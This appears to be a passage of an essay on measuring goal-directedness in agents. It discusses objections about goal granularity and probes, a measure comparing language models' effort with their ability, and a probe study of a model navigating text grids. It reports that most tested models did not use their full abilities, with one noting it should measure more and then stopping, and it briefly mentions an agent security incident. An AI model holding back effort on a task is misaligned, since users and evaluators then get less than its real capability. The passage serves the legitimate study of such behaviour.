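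Rajcic and Søgaard admit that the stone may not be a problem for the measure, since it can't affect anything. They think the black hole is harder, because we could draw the mouse's choice as a cause of where it ends up, and the proof about things beyond an agent's influence might not apply. But the definition still gives zero. If every direction leads to the same score, a mouse that wants the black hole has no reason to prefer any direction, so supposing that it has this goal predicts its choices no better than guessing.

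Rajcic and Søgaard also describe two mice in one grid. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other must decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. It may have to consider what the first mouse thinks the second will do, and so on. Exact calculations soon become impossible in practice. They take this as a sign that the models are inadequate. The difficulty is a good reason to distrust scores from simple grids when agents interact, but a quantity that is hard to calculate can still have a definite value.

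### Which cheese?

Their most serious objection concerns what they call granularity. Whenever we describe a goal, we can add another condition and ask whether the agent wanted that too. If the mouse wants cheese, we can ask whether it wants this piece or any piece, whether mozzarella would do, and whether it wants to eat the cheese now or have it for later. Perhaps it only wants to stop being hungry. Similarly, a tennis player may want to win, or to win within a certain time.

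Psychologists face the same question when they interpret a reach. In *Will any doll do?*, Spaepen and Spelke (2007) designed six experiments to test how broadly 12-month-olds understand a person's reach. An infant might think the person is reaching for one particular object, for any orange dump truck, or for anything of a wider kind. We can learn what the infant assumes from such experiments, but to learn what the person wanted, we would have to hide the truck and offer her others.

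We can test many of Rajcic and Søgaard's questions this way. For example, they ask whether the mouse would run after a new piece of cheese that replaced the old one, and which part it would go for if we separated the cheese from its proteins. If the mouse ignores the old piece and runs to a fresh one, it probably did not want the old piece in particular. No one could carry out every such test, so an observer will always be somewhat unsure how narrow the goal is. But two mice with the same dispositions would give the same results in every test, so the objection doesn't show that such mice could want different things.

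Some questions about what an agent wants may have no answer. A mouse that has only ever met cheddar may have no settled tendency to accept or refuse mozzarella. Peirce thought that desires are general and often vague, and it would be odd to insist that the mouse must want either cheddar alone or every sort of cheese. In other cases, no test can distinguish two descriptions of a goal, such as maximising the number of biscuits in a jar and maximising the square of that number. The observer then has to rely on something besides behaviour or accept either description.

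Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They are right that the score depends on which outcomes we choose to consider. But once we have chosen them, the system's behaviour determines the score, and we can be wrong about what it is.

### Effort compared with ability

An agent may do badly because it can't do better or because it isn't trying. To separate these, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare what a language model achieves with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully. Their measure is

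(actual result − random result) ÷ (result at full ability − random result)

A score of 1 means that the model used all its relevant abilities, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and each measurement is off by about a tenth, so measuring a block several times helps. The researchers first asked the model, as a separate task, to estimate one block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated the towers it would have built if it had measured equally well in the tower task. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, the model's measuring ability should allow 17, and it actually averages 16.5. Its score is its actual gain over random towers, 1.5, divided by the gain its ability should allow, 2, which gives 0.75.

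Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with thirty runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most of the models did not use their full abilities. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Telling one model to "really go for it" helped, but did not bring it up to its full ability. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, including one in which a tower kept falling down and they could either rebuild it or give up. The researchers take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model.

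Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that this approach might deal with the stone and the black hole. Its formula gives no value for either. The stone's actual, random and best possible results are all the same, so the formula divides zero by zero. This seems right, because we can hardly say how hard a thing is trying if trying would make no difference.

The measure uses more of an agent's dispositions than its performance on a single task, because we judge the agent's towers partly by how well it measures one block on its own. But the comparison assumes that models try at least as hard on the small tasks as on the large ones. The researchers also chose the goal and put it in the instructions. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or to finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early may therefore be trying half-heartedly to build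 a tall tower, or trying quite hard to build a fairly tall one quickly, and its score would be the same either way. To tell these apart, we could make extra measurements quicker than skipping them and see whether the model then took more.

### Why looking inside may not help

When behaviour leaves doubts about an agent's goal, researchers can examine its internal states. In neural networks they do this with probes, small programs that learn to read a particular kind of information from those states. Rajcic and Søgaard give several reasons why probes may not settle what a network's goal is.

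One difficulty is that different systems, or different parts of one system, can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, so a probe that detects one mechanism may miss another. They tested this with up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two simple sorting tasks. They then trained another program to identify a network's task from its weights, but it did no better than chance.

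This experiment is weaker than the argument it is meant to support. The networks only sorted points into two groups, so it is a stretch to say that they had goals. The program also received only their raw weights, not their responses to inputs, and its failure to read the networks this way doesn't show that every other method would fail.

Their other reasons are better. What an agent is looking for may not be fully represented inside it. Their example is a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. If we examined its brain, we might find a representation of yellow but not of cheese. They also cite work on real mice whose brains seem to track progress through a task without needing an explicit representation of the goal.

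The granularity problem recurs with probes. To train a probe for goals, someone must first label examples with the goal in each. If it isn't clear whether a mouse wants cheddar in particular or any cheese, the labeller has to decide, and the probe will learn that decision. An inner state might be what makes a mouse want cheddar, but we can't use a probe to show this until we know what counts as wanting cheddar.

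### A language model with a bad map

Evidence about an agent's inner workings can still change how we judge its mistakes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines such evidence with behavioural tests of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model. The model saw a grid as text and had to move to a goal square, one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 squares to 15 by 15, and from open floors to mazes. The model attempted each grid ten times, and each combination of size and wall density had ten grids.

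The model chose an optimal move 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent on the largest. It made no mistakes on open grids and was right 66.6 per cent of the time in the densest mazes. Rotating a grid, reflecting it or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was not just following habits such as preferring to move right.

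In another set of tests, the researchers added a key. When the model needed the key to open a door, it collected the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The runs without a door showed that the model also had a weaker attraction to keys themselves, which the runs with a door could not reveal because the model needed the key anyway.

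The researchers trained a probe to predict what was in each square from the model's internal states. It was right about 70 per cent of the time. The probe was poor at locating walls, but even on the largest grids its best guesses for the positions of the model and the goal were, on average, within two squares of the truth. They then treated the probe's predictions as the model's own map and worked out the best moves on that map.

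On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Suppose the goal is straight ahead, but the model's map puts it a little to the left. When the model steps left, an observer who sees only the real grid will think it has stopped heading for the goal. An observer who also sees the map will think it is still trying to reach the goal but has misjudged where the goal is. These moves would be like the man's search for his keys in the empty drawer.

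That figure warrants caution. The model has only four possible moves, and two of them are often equally good, so some wrong moves will match a faulty map by coincidence. Overall, the real grid accounted for the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map did. The model also may not use the information that the probe reads. Its choice of moves did not change when the researchers altered its inner states at a single layer, only when they altered every layer at once.

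Even if the map is accurate, it is evidence of the model's beliefs, not its goal. The researchers had given the model the goal in its instructions and assumed that goal when they worked out the best moves on the map. From the model's internals, they learned that many of its errors need not be evidence that it lacked the goal. Further behaviour could have supported the same conclusion. A model that is mistaken about the goal's location should move differently if someone tells it exactly where the goal is, while one that has stopped trying to reach it should not. The probe saves us from running every such test, but it doesn't show that two models could respond identically in all of them and still have different goals.

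A language model's written reasoning is another source of evidence about its goals. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used both the recorded reasoning and the conduct of OpenAI's agents to judge their motives in a security incident. Rajcic and Søgaard are wary of such records, because readers have to interpret them and may disagree.

In the study by Everitt and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then carried on without them. We might have concluded from its conduct alone that it did not know measuring again would help. Its reasoning makes that unlikely, though we can't tell from it why the model stopped measuring.
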